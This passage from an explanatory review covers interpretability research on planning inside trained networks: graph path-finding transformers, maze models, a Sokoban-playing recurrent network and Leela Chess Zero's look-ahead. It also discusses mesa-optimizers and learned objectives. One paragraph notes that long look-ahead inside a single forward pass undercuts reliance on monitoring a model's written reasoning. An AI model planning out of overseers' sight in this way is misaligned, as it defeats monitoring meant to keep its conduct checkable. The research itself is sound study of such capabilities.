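The chain has now reached the current node, so the next step is 2. Since the first layer only prepares the edges, six layers can climb at most five of them.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. In this method, an experimenter states what an activation represents, then replaces it with one from a different input where it should represent the same thing. If the statement is right, the network should perform as before. Here the claim was that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. They swapped head outputs between trees that had the same node at that distance above the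 goal but otherwise differed. The network kept almost all of its performance on paths of up to five edges, which implies that it needs little else from each head.

### Paths longer than the network can climb

The network also solves most trees with longer paths, partly by starting from several nodes at once. Some positions in the input, such as the commas between edges, hold no information the task requires, and the network uses them as working memory. At each of these positions it starts from some node in the tree, usually the same one for a given position, and climbs from there. If the last position holds the chain B→C→G and a spare position holds A→E→B, the final layers can join them at B.

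After the fourth layer, a probe could read the stored chains from the spare positions with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 93 out of 100. Patching in activations from another tree at those positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and a large effect on longer paths, where climbing from the goal alone should run out.

Patching did not account for all of the behaviour on long paths, because the network also has a fallback, which is to move to a child that isn't a leaf. In the last two layers, the heads use each edge to lower the score of the node it points to and raise the score of the node it leaves, but they ignore edges leaving the current node. Most nodes in the middle of the tree gain and lose about equally. Leaves only lose, and children of the current node that have children of their own only gain. The fallback works well on long paths because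 a 16-node tree with a long path has few forks.

The researchers trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root. They report that other orders seemed to produce similar mechanisms with small variations.

### Merging paths at every node

In general graphs a node can have several parents, so tracing back from the goal may lead to more than one node. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Given a start and a goal, the network had to output the next node on any path between them.

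What the transformer learned depended heavily on the training graphs. In randomly generated graphs, the answer is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. The researchers then built a training set with equal numbers of problems at each look-ahead distance up to 20 steps, and added extra edges so that simple shortcuts would fail. A six-layer network trained on this set was almost perfect on all of their test sets.

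The algorithm they recovered resembles the chain-joining in the tree network, but it runs at every node and in every layer. The position for each node stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, attention copies in the set stored for a node at the edge of this one, and the two sets merge. If node 1's set extends four steps and includes node 5, whose set also extends four steps, one merge can extend node 1's set to eight steps. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer, whereas backward chaining from a single position adds one edge per layer.

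To find this, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time to see which mattered, then changed individual input nodes to see what information each important attention step relied on. They linked the steps into a graph for each of 2,000 inputs. For nearly all inputs, an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the correct path to the final output. The method found no such pattern in an untrained network. However, it discards attention steps that fit neither merging nor copying from nodes connected to the start or goal, so the network may also be doing something else.

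Many of the merges were smaller than they could have been. A network trained on look-aheads up to 12 solved those of 13 and 14 but none longer, although doubling the distance at every layer would have let it handle much longer ones. Like the regression networks that failed on larger numbers, it had learned a general method only to the extent that its training required.

Larger graphs were harder to learn. With eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and making the networks bigger did not clearly help.

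### Maps of mazes

Mazes are path-finding problems on a grid. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) showed that an entire maze could be reconstructed from a transformer's activations at a single token. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues studied two six-layer transformers that solved about 95 percent of their mazes. In both, first-layer attention heads gathered the two ends of each passage at the semicolon that followed it in the input, much as the tree network joins its edges. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual passages. When the researchers switched on the feature for a passage that did not exist, the network could draw a route through it, though in one of the two networks this worked in only 35 percent of attempts.

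These networks therefore contain a map of the maze, and the map affects the route. A search could use this map, but neither study traced how the network gets from the map to a route, so they don't establish whether it searches.

### How depth limits look-ahead

Because the distance can double with every layer, a fixed number of layers limits look-ahead less tightly than one might expect. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, constructed a transformer with $k$ layers that can look ahead

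$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, for any $k \geq 3$. The first layer records the edges, and the second collects the nodes one step from each end of every edge. The next $k - 3$ layers each double that distance. The last layer checks which children of the current node have the goal within range, and the move to the child adds the 1. With six layers the distance goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which gives a look-ahead of 9. Ten layers give 129.

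The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. It sets no maximum number of steps, and the six-layer network of Saparov and colleagues already managed 20. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) proposes a maximum for following a chain of facts, under certain assumptions about how information spreads through attention. With $L$ layers, chains of at least $2^{L-1}$ steps can be solved only when the facts come in a favourable order, and chains of more than $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ steps cannot be solved. For three layers, both expressions equal 4. A trained three-layer network was right every time at three steps, 46 percent of the time at four and 25 percent at five.

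Training a network on problems it cannot solve can also worsen what it learns about easier ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained a simplified one-layer model to tell which nodes in a graph are connected. The model learned a proper algorithm when connected nodes in the training graphs were at most three steps apart. When they could be four steps apart, it struggled to learn the algorithm and began to rely on a heuristic.

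### How training limits it further

Most networks fall well short of these theoretical distances. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. They trained each network on a single branch length, so its training included no easier problems with shorter branches. By contrast, in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on proofs that amount to path-finding, and raised the look-ahead a little each time the model reached 98 percent accuracy.

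| Network | Training | Look-ahead reached in one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers (Xu and colleagues) | One length only | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B (Xu and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on one length only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off (Xu and colleagues) | Examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Small transformer, 6 layers (Saparov and colleagues) | All lengths up to 20, mixed | 20 |
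| Qwen3-0.6B (Huang and colleagues) | All lengths up to 128, mixed | 128 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (Huang and colleagues) | Gradually increasing lengths | 256 |

The gap is even wider than it appears in the table, because Xu and colleagues counted any result clearly above chance, while the other entries are for nearly perfect accuracy. A model with 0.6 billion weights looked much further ahead than GPT-5.4, so the low numbers are mostly due to the difficulty of discovering the method from scratch. As further evidence, language models that Xu and colleagues trained on five steps beat chance at up to eight, but those trained directly on six, seven or eight never learned anything.

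When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on mixed lengths up to 256 from the start, its accuracy stalled at about 45 percent. Gradual training also has limits, because each extra step took more training than the last. Extrapolating from this slowdown, they estimate that Qwen3-0.6B would level off at around 324 steps, and three models from the older Pythia family at 51, 82 and 235, from smallest to largest. Scale therefore helps here, whereas Saparov and colleagues found that it did not help networks trained from scratch on mixed lengths.

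### Writing the search out

A network that writes down each step can use its output as memory, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the search. Ma and Sojoudi show that two layers are enough for exact depth-first search. One head gives a high score to every child of the current node that hasn't yet appeared in the text. Another gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The network therefore moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise backtracks. For trees, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to write out the path in either direction.

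Star graphs became easy when models wrote out the steps. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path from the goal back to the start, and the models solved 20-step problems after 20 training updates. Saparov and colleagues had less success training models to write out a depth-first search in general graphs. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but larger graphs were harder to learn, probably because the network had to keep track of which branches it had explored.

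A written-out search is much easier to monitor than one inside a forward pass, because a person can read it. Xu and colleagues see the short look-ahead they measured as support for monitoring what models write, since a model that can't plan far ahead internally has to write its plan out. The results of Huang and colleagues weaken that argument, because they used fairly simple training to move much longer look-ahead into a single forward pass.

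### Following links or comparing candidates

Backward chaining in a tree involves no choice. Node 7's only parent is 5, and 5's only parent is 2, so the climb reaches 2 without evaluating 3, the other possible first move. The network represents a goal and uses future steps to pick the present one, which is look-ahead and can reasonably be called planning. But it does not search in the sense of generating alternatives and choosing among them by score.

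Merging paths comes closer. The network works out which nodes many of the others can reach, and a child qualifies if it can reach the goal. One could call this a score with two possible values, but Saparov and colleagues accepted any path to the goal, so nothing in training favoured a better route over a worse one. Ma and Sojoudi's construction also applies a yes-or-no test and takes the first child that passes, even if another is closer to the goal. The tree network builds its spare chains before the goal appears in the input, so this part of its work doesn't depend on the goal and is more like indexing the tree than searching it.

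The tree network's fallback is the part that most resembles scoring, because it ranks some children above others. But it only tests for dead ends and does not use the goal's location.

Transformers can learn to choose by score when the task requires it. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained them to imitate search algorithms in a hidden tree, including one that always expands the most promising unexplored branch. At each step the environment supplied the new options and an estimate of the value of the node just visited, so the network only had to choose where to go next. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that a simplified transformer can learn depth-first search in a hidden tree from a reward for reaching the goal. If the goal is more likely to be on some branches than others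 and later rewards count for less, it learns to try the likelier branches first. Both networks search through their actions, one visible step at a time, which may or may not fit the 2019 definition.

In the tree, star and maze tasks, only one route was correct. Researchers could test whether a transformer compares routes within a forward pass by training it on graphs with several routes to the goal, each of a different length, and rewarding only the shortest. If increasing the length that the network internally represents for one route made it switch to another, that would be good evidence that it compares them.

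### From trained-for-purpose networks to language models

Small networks trained only on path-finding show that ordinary gradient descent can produce an algorithm like this without anyone designing it, but they are much weaker evidence about how often it does. Saparov and colleagues had to balance their training data carefully, and the same architecture trained on random graphs did not learn to look far ahead. Ordinary text is probably more like the random graphs, since problems that need long look-ahead are rare in real reasoning data. The tree network's inputs were also unusually convenient, because they used different tokens for a node depending on whether it was at the start or end of an edge.

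Some evidence suggests that language models use similar methods. When Xu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on branches longer than those in training, the models often named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first. Such answers made up 95 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. A chain that climbs from the goal and stops too early would produce this mistake. However, the researchers examined attention only in their small transformer, where it concentrated on the edges between the goal and the start.

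Qwen3-0.6B's behaviour also narrows down the possible mechanisms without identifying the one it uses. The model has 28 layers, so it could not cover 256 steps by climbing one edge per layer from a single position. It presumably combines longer stretches somehow. Without pretraining on text, the same model starting from random weights needed about 117 times as much computation to reach a look-ahead of 35. A larger Qwen model did better on most of 14 other reasoning tests when the artificial proofs it trained on became harder gradually than when they were at full difficulty from the start. What the models learned was therefore not limited to one kind of puzzle, but nobody has yet traced the circuit responsible.

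## A planning algorithm read out of a Sokoban-playing network

Researchers have traced the planning algorithm of a small recurrent, convolutional network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, in places down to the weights that carry out each step. The network is not a transformer, but this is one of the most detailed accounts of planning inside a trained network. Unlike most of the tree and maze tasks, Sokoban usually offers more than one route for a box, so the network has alternatives to compare.

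In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid with walls and has to push every box onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on levels with four boxes by model-free reinforcement learning. The network takes the level as input and outputs a move, and training adjusts its weights according to the reward. The method is called model-free because the network has no built-in simulator of the game and isn't trained to predict what a move will do.

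The network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The layers are convolutional, meaning they update each square's numbers from those at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The network is also recurrent, meaning the numbers carry over from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of new levels. ATreeC, which has a built-in tree search like TreeQN's, solved 57 percent.

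### Signs of planning in its behaviour

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to think. In the same year, Hubinger and colleagues instead based their definition on what happens inside the system.

To test the effect of thinking time, Guez and colleagues held the agent still at the start of a level and showed the network the same image repeatedly. It solved about 5 percent more of the harder levels, although training had never included such a pause. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy with 1.29 million weights and found that six thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7 percent. On the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target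 about four steps too early when it started immediately.

The agent sometimes paces, walking in a circle back to where it began without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Most of this happens in the first five steps of a level, and about three quarters of these early circles disappeared when the researchers gave the network six thinking steps first. They also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced many of their circles with standing still but spent about the same total time stalling. Pacing therefore seems to be mostly a way to get more time for computation, though a few of the circles may be accidents.

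A 2024 post by the same group, *Pacing outside the box*, already called the network a mesa-optimizer based on such behaviour. A reader asked how they knew that the network used the extra time to look ahead, rather than to extract more complicated features of the current position, as a deeper network would. Behaviour alone could not show which of these the network was doing.

### Reading the plan from the activations

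Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design that they had trained themselves. They set three conditions for planning:

1. The agent forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

For the first condition, they probed for two concepts at every square. The first is whether the agent will later step onto the square and from which side, and the second is whether a box will later be pushed off it and in which direction. Each probe received only one layer's 32 numbers at that square, yet did far better than a probe given the visible board instead. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

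The arrows also showed how plans develop. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, which resembles bidirectional search, a textbook method. In one level, the arrows first traced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. In another, the network changed which target it planned to use for a box. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the probes predicted its later behaviour better as the ticks went by. This partly answers the reader's question, because the extra time improves a representation of future moves.

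To test the third condition, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated this with random vectors of similar size.

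| Layer | Agent's own route | Same, random vectors | Route of a box | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans clearly influence the agent, though these levels were simple and handmade. On hard levels from the standard collection, Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe to change the direction of a box's next push and succeeded in 49 percent of attempts. Many failures came from directions that would have left the box stuck against a wall. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that did not trap the box, the figure rose to 82.5 percent. If they steered the agent onto a poor plan and then stopped interfering, it usually found a better one.

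The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Bush and colleagues inferred evaluation from examples in which the network replaced a bad plan with a better one, but a network that only repaired its routes until the pieces joined up would produce similar examples. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, an early talk on this research, Garriga-Alonso guessed that the network would contain candidate plans, each with an evaluation that a probe could detect. He and his colleagues looked for this in the 2024 study and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the narrow sense of scoring several plans and choosing the best.

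Their probes could predict the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly from the whole grid. But the probes were probably just counting the squares the agent was going to step on, since each step carries a fixed penalty. The researchers saw no sign of separate values for separate plans. The thinking time a level required also did not track how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, had to do on it.

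### How the network builds a plan

A year later, much the same group changed its mind after studying the network's weights. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares, which makes it a map of the level. They found that 59 of the channels store the plan, and called them path channels. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value at a square means a box on that square will be pushed right. Other path channels track the agent's own movements or combine several directions.

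Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover ten to fifty steps ahead. This matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first push is over.

The researchers checked that these channels hold the plan by erasing their memory, replacing their values with what the network would have computed had it started from a blank state one step earlier. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 percent.

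They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Both together | 88.1% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one. The earlier probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

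Four mechanisms build the plan:

- **Starting points.** The first weights to process the image begin short pieces of path at boxes, at targets and at the agent.
- **Extension.** Small grids of weights, which the researchers call plan-extension kernels, lengthen each piece. If a box is going to be pushed right from one square, it will arrive at the next square to the right, so the forward kernel raises the "push right" value there. The backward kernel does the reverse, working out where a box must have come from. Weaker kernels add turns.
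- **Pruning.** Walls produce negative values. The kernels that extend a path also carry these back along it, which weakens a route that leads nowhere.
- **Competition.** At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so the strongest direction wins. The long-term channels take no part in this, which protects plans for later.

The competition is easiest to see in a level where a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are visible in the activations after the first few layers. The pieces of each route grow from both ends, and within two steps "down" has won at the box's square, because the weights by which each direction reinforces itself happen to be slightly larger for down. When the researchers set the weights connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. The network had therefore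 represented both routes at once and eliminated one, which the 2024 study had looked for but not found.

### One plan built, blocked and revised

These mechanisms all work together in a 20 by 20 level. The network starts one chain of activations at a box and another at a target. The target's chain runs backward until it reaches a junction, D1, where it can go straight, which corresponds to pushing the box down, or turn, which corresponds to pushing it right. The kernels for straight lines are much stronger than those for turns, so "down" wins the competition and the chain continues straight.

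The chain reaches a wall at D2, turns, and continues in a channel for pushes to the right until it hits another wall at D3, a dead end. The wall at D3 produces a strong negative value, which the kernels carry back along the path towards D2. This weakens the "down" value at D1 until "right" is no longer suppressed. The chain then extends from D1 in the other direction and meets the chain from the box. The network takes four time steps, or twelve ticks, to get from the collision at D3 to the finished route.

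If the negative value at D3 causes the network to backtrack, removing it should prevent that. The researchers forced the values at the wall squares to be positive, and the network tried to join the two chains through the wall. They repeated the test on moments from 512 levels when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Reversing the value's sign prevented the weakening in 85 percent of cases in long-term channels and 49 percent in short-term ones. The lower figure is not surprising, because short-term channels also receive negative values from the competition between directions.

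### How far the explanation carries

On 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions of this level, the network fails. The path activations fade as they spread and disappear after 10 to 15 squares, probably because training on 10 by 10 grids never required more. If so, strengthening the weights that maintain the hidden state should help, and multiplying them by 1.2 (the paper's main text gives 1.4) did let the network solve the 40 by 40 level without retraining. Larger multipliers could leave the plan looping. The network's final part accepts only one size of grid, so to run the network on large grids, the researchers replaced that part with a small probe that reads off the next move.

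This repair is good evidence for the explanation because the researchers used the mechanism to work out why the network was failing and how to fix it. It also makes the failure look different from that of the regression transformers on larger numbers. The Sokoban network's procedure can work well beyond its training range, but the signal it relies on is too weak to reach that far.

The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four also had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same clear pattern of competition. In the original network, the competition emerged within the first 1 percent of training. So these structures do not seem to be an accident of one training run, at least for this design and this game. The design probably helps a good deal, because its grid of numbers matches the puzzle's grid.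 Guez and colleagues found that recurrent layers without this spatial structure performed poorly.

### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

The study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 under a new title, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. In the slides for their talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". They are more forceful in the paper, where they say their work settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They don't count the regression transformers of von Oswald and colleagues, because fitting a line to examples is not agentic behaviour.

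Most of the parts of a search are there, in unusual forms.

| Part of a search | What does the job in the network | How it differs from a textbook search |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Pieces of path, several active at once | They are routes for single boxes, and the network has no unified picture of a future board |
| Transition model | Plan-extension kernels | It covers where a push takes a box and which moves a wall rules out |
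| Evaluation | The strength of the activation along a path | The same numbers store the plan and its score |
| Choice | Competition between directions at a square | Unequal weights favour some directions |

The third row explains why the earlier attempt to find plan values failed. The researchers had expected the network to store a score alongside each plan, but a path's score is how strongly the path is active. The winning path also determines the agent's moves, so the network meets three of the four conditions in the 2019 definition fairly well: it has candidates, a process that selects among them, and an output that depends on which one is selected.

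The remaining condition, an explicitly represented objective, is the hardest to judge. Targets add positive values and walls add negative ones, so a strong path is roughly one that leads to a target and isn't blocked. The slides describe this as "sort of a value function". It differs from the training reward, which also subtracts 0.1 for every step. The path channels don't record a route's length, and the network usually finds short routes only because they join up sooner.

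Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose a worse route. They started it with two partial routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long when complete and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because its last stretch was straight and so arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one still had two, the network chose the shorter one. They conclude that the network's learned objective favors plans that are close to completion, and that this differs from the reward, though harmlessly.

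Another reading is that the network has no objective concerning route length, and that the speed at which activations spread is a substitute that takes little compute. An ordinary search program can also return a longer route because of a simplification in its code, without having long routes as its objective. To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to find the objective somewhere outside the search mechanism.

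The interventions described here redirect a route or stop it from being pruned, but they do not change its destination. The best place to look for the objective may be the weights that start a chain at each target. If a researcher changed these weights so that chains started at another kind of square, and the agent then pushed boxes there as skilfully as before, one could both read out the objective and change it. The modified agent would also be a controlled version of the maze agent that navigates skilfully to red objects instead of doors.

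Even if the Sokoban network is a learned optimizer, we may not learn much about danger from that fact. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about the work that led to the Sokoban studies, describes a convolutional network that solves mazes by marking dead ends and spreading the marks until only the correct path remains. Its author calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to teach much about more capable systems. The Sokoban network solves a harder problem, but its goals are also limited, since it can only aim to put boxes on targets, wherever the targets are.

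The reverse-engineering is also incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. These seem to influence the agent's moves only through the path channels, but some matter on difficult levels. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes change which plan wins, for unknown reasons. The researchers also cannot explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. This matters because the order of the boxes is often what makes a Sokoban level hard, and the competition they traced is between routes for a single box. If the network compares whole solutions, it does so in the part they have not yet explained.

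## Look-ahead inside a chess-playing transformer

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine built to win games, unlike most of the small networks described so far, which researchers built to study. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that recent versions beat the perennial champion Stockfish in several tournaments. If training for a hard task produces unintended look-ahead, an engine like this is a good place to find it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that in some positions Leela's transformer represents a move it will make later and uses that representation to choose its current move.

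### A network trained to predict a search

Leela combines a transformer with a tree search, following the design of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The transformer's policy head gives every legal move a probability, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search starts from the current position and repeatedly walks down the tree of possible continuations. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give its rule. At each position it follows the move with the largest value of

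$$Q + cP\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n} ,$$

where $Q$ is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move, $P$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $n$ counts the visits to the move, $N$ counts the visits to all the moves available there, and $c$ sets how much exploring the search does. The search therefore favours moves that have turned out well, along with moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. The engine plays the move with the most visits, and training teaches the policy head to predict the visit counts.

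Jenner and colleagues removed the tree search and studied single forward passes. Programmers wrote the search, as they did in TreeQN, so only an algorithm inside the transformer could count as learned. Training on the results of a search rewards the transformer for guessing what the search would find. It could guess by looking ahead or by recognising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. It guesses well, judging by a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only the policy head of a slightly smaller version and reached ratings above 2600, far higher than those of most amateurs.

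The transformer has 15 layers of 24 attention heads and about 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as one token. It scores a move from square $s$ to square $t$ by taking the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the final activations at $s$ and the other from those at $t$. Information about the present move therefore has to end up on that move's squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on those moves' squares, so they looked there. A transformer that reads a game as a list of moves would have no such obvious place to look.

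An extra module in the model adjusts the attention scores using information from the whole board, which makes it hard to explain why a head attends where it does. Jenner and colleagues set that question aside and studied what information the heads move and whether it affects the model's output.

### Choosing positions that need look-ahead

A strong player can choose many moves without calculating, so the researchers looked for positions where that would fail. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. In these studies a move is one player's turn, so the third move is the solver's second.

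They then used Leela and a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, to filter the puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 percent and Leela gave each at least 50 percent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the line was more or less forced. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, remained. In 83 percent of these, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece.

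Activation patching also needs a second version of each position. If the two versions differ too much, nearly every activation changes and patching reveals little. The researchers generated a few hundred small changes per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 percent but hardly affected the weak network's rating of that move. From these they chose the change that altered the weak network's preferences least. The chosen change therefore greatly affects the solution in a way that simple rules of thumb tend to miss.

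### One puzzle through the layers

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black has to take it with the h-pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate down the file the pawn has left. The corrupted version of the puzzle differs at h6, on the same file. Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the corrupted version into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

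| Part of the network | Square where patching does most damage | Role of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | h6 | The only square that differs in the input |
| Middle layers | h4 | Where the rook will give checkmate |
| Late layers | g6 | Where the knight is about to go |

The results in the first and last rows are expected of any network with this design. The middle row is the evidence for look-ahead, because h4 is not involved in the move the network is choosing.

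The pattern holds across the whole set of puzzles. The researchers measured damage by the drop in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching whichever of the 61 remaining squares did the most damage in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce the probability from 50 percent to 37 percent. Patching the squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. The researchers don't know why, though the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

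To find what carries the information from h4 to g6, the researchers patched the attention heads one at a time. L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest effect. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, its highest attention weight was the one with its query at the first move's target and its key at the third move's target, which copies information from the later move's square to the earlier one's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Such a large effect from one weight is striking because the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights in each forward pass.

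Other heads seem to work out what the later move would achieve. The researchers inspected attention patterns and found 22 heads that mostly attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. In the example, their test would block information flowing out of h4 in the rook heads, except to d4. The network could then still represent the rook's arrival, but not what the rook attacks from there. They ran this test on puzzles with more than three moves, where the third move still had consequences to work out. Blocking the information lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

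Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar chain in BT4, a newer Leela network, using interpretable features for both the attention layers and the MLPs. In a position with the same knight sacrifice and rook mate, features for a rook attack became active at h4, and another feature carried this information to g6. Features at g6 also represented the h7 pawn's defense of that square.

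### Reading the later move from the activations

If the third move's target square holds information about the third move, a probe should be able to identify the move. Jenner and colleagues modelled theirs on an attention head. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, it scores every square $y$ as the possible target $t_3$ of the third move:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big((U h_y)^\top (V h_{t_1})\big) ,$$

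where $h$ is the activation at a square and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. A second probe of the same form then finds the square that the piece comes from. On puzzles that they had held back from training, the first probe named the right target 92 percent of the time using activations from layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights, so it was not solving the puzzles by itself.

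The high figure is partly due to how the puzzles were selected, since the network solves all of them and each has a single best line. Still, the probe, patching and ablation results together are good evidence of look-ahead in these positions.

The evidence is much weaker outside sacrifices. In the 17 percent of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, most effects followed the same pattern but were smaller. The pattern reversed for L12H12, where zeroing the single weight had less effect than zeroing all the others. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they say that they have no precise account of the algorithm and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. They also note that they studied only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares lines.

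### How far ahead the network looks

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to the same network on longer puzzles. He sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, such as the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one.

Patching the fifth move's target square also had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the solver's second move is another sacrifice, but almost none in 11233 puzzles. L12H12 responded to the sequence of sacrifice, capture and follow-up wherever it occurred in the line, and sometimes copied information directly from the fifth move's square to the first. A mechanism that works at more than one point in a line is more general than a memorised response to a particular position. There were exceptions, and in three-move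 puzzles without a recapture on the first square, no single head stood out.

The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz describes this as considering up to seven moves ahead. That count includes the current move and both players' turns, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

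Success on long puzzles is a poor measure of how far ahead a network looks. Lin and colleagues found that BT4, without search, solved 97.0 percent of puzzles with a checkmate in two of the solver's moves and 70.7 percent of those with a checkmate in five, which takes nine turns counting the opponent's replies. BT4 may look further ahead than the older network, or it may find good first moves without representing how the line ends.

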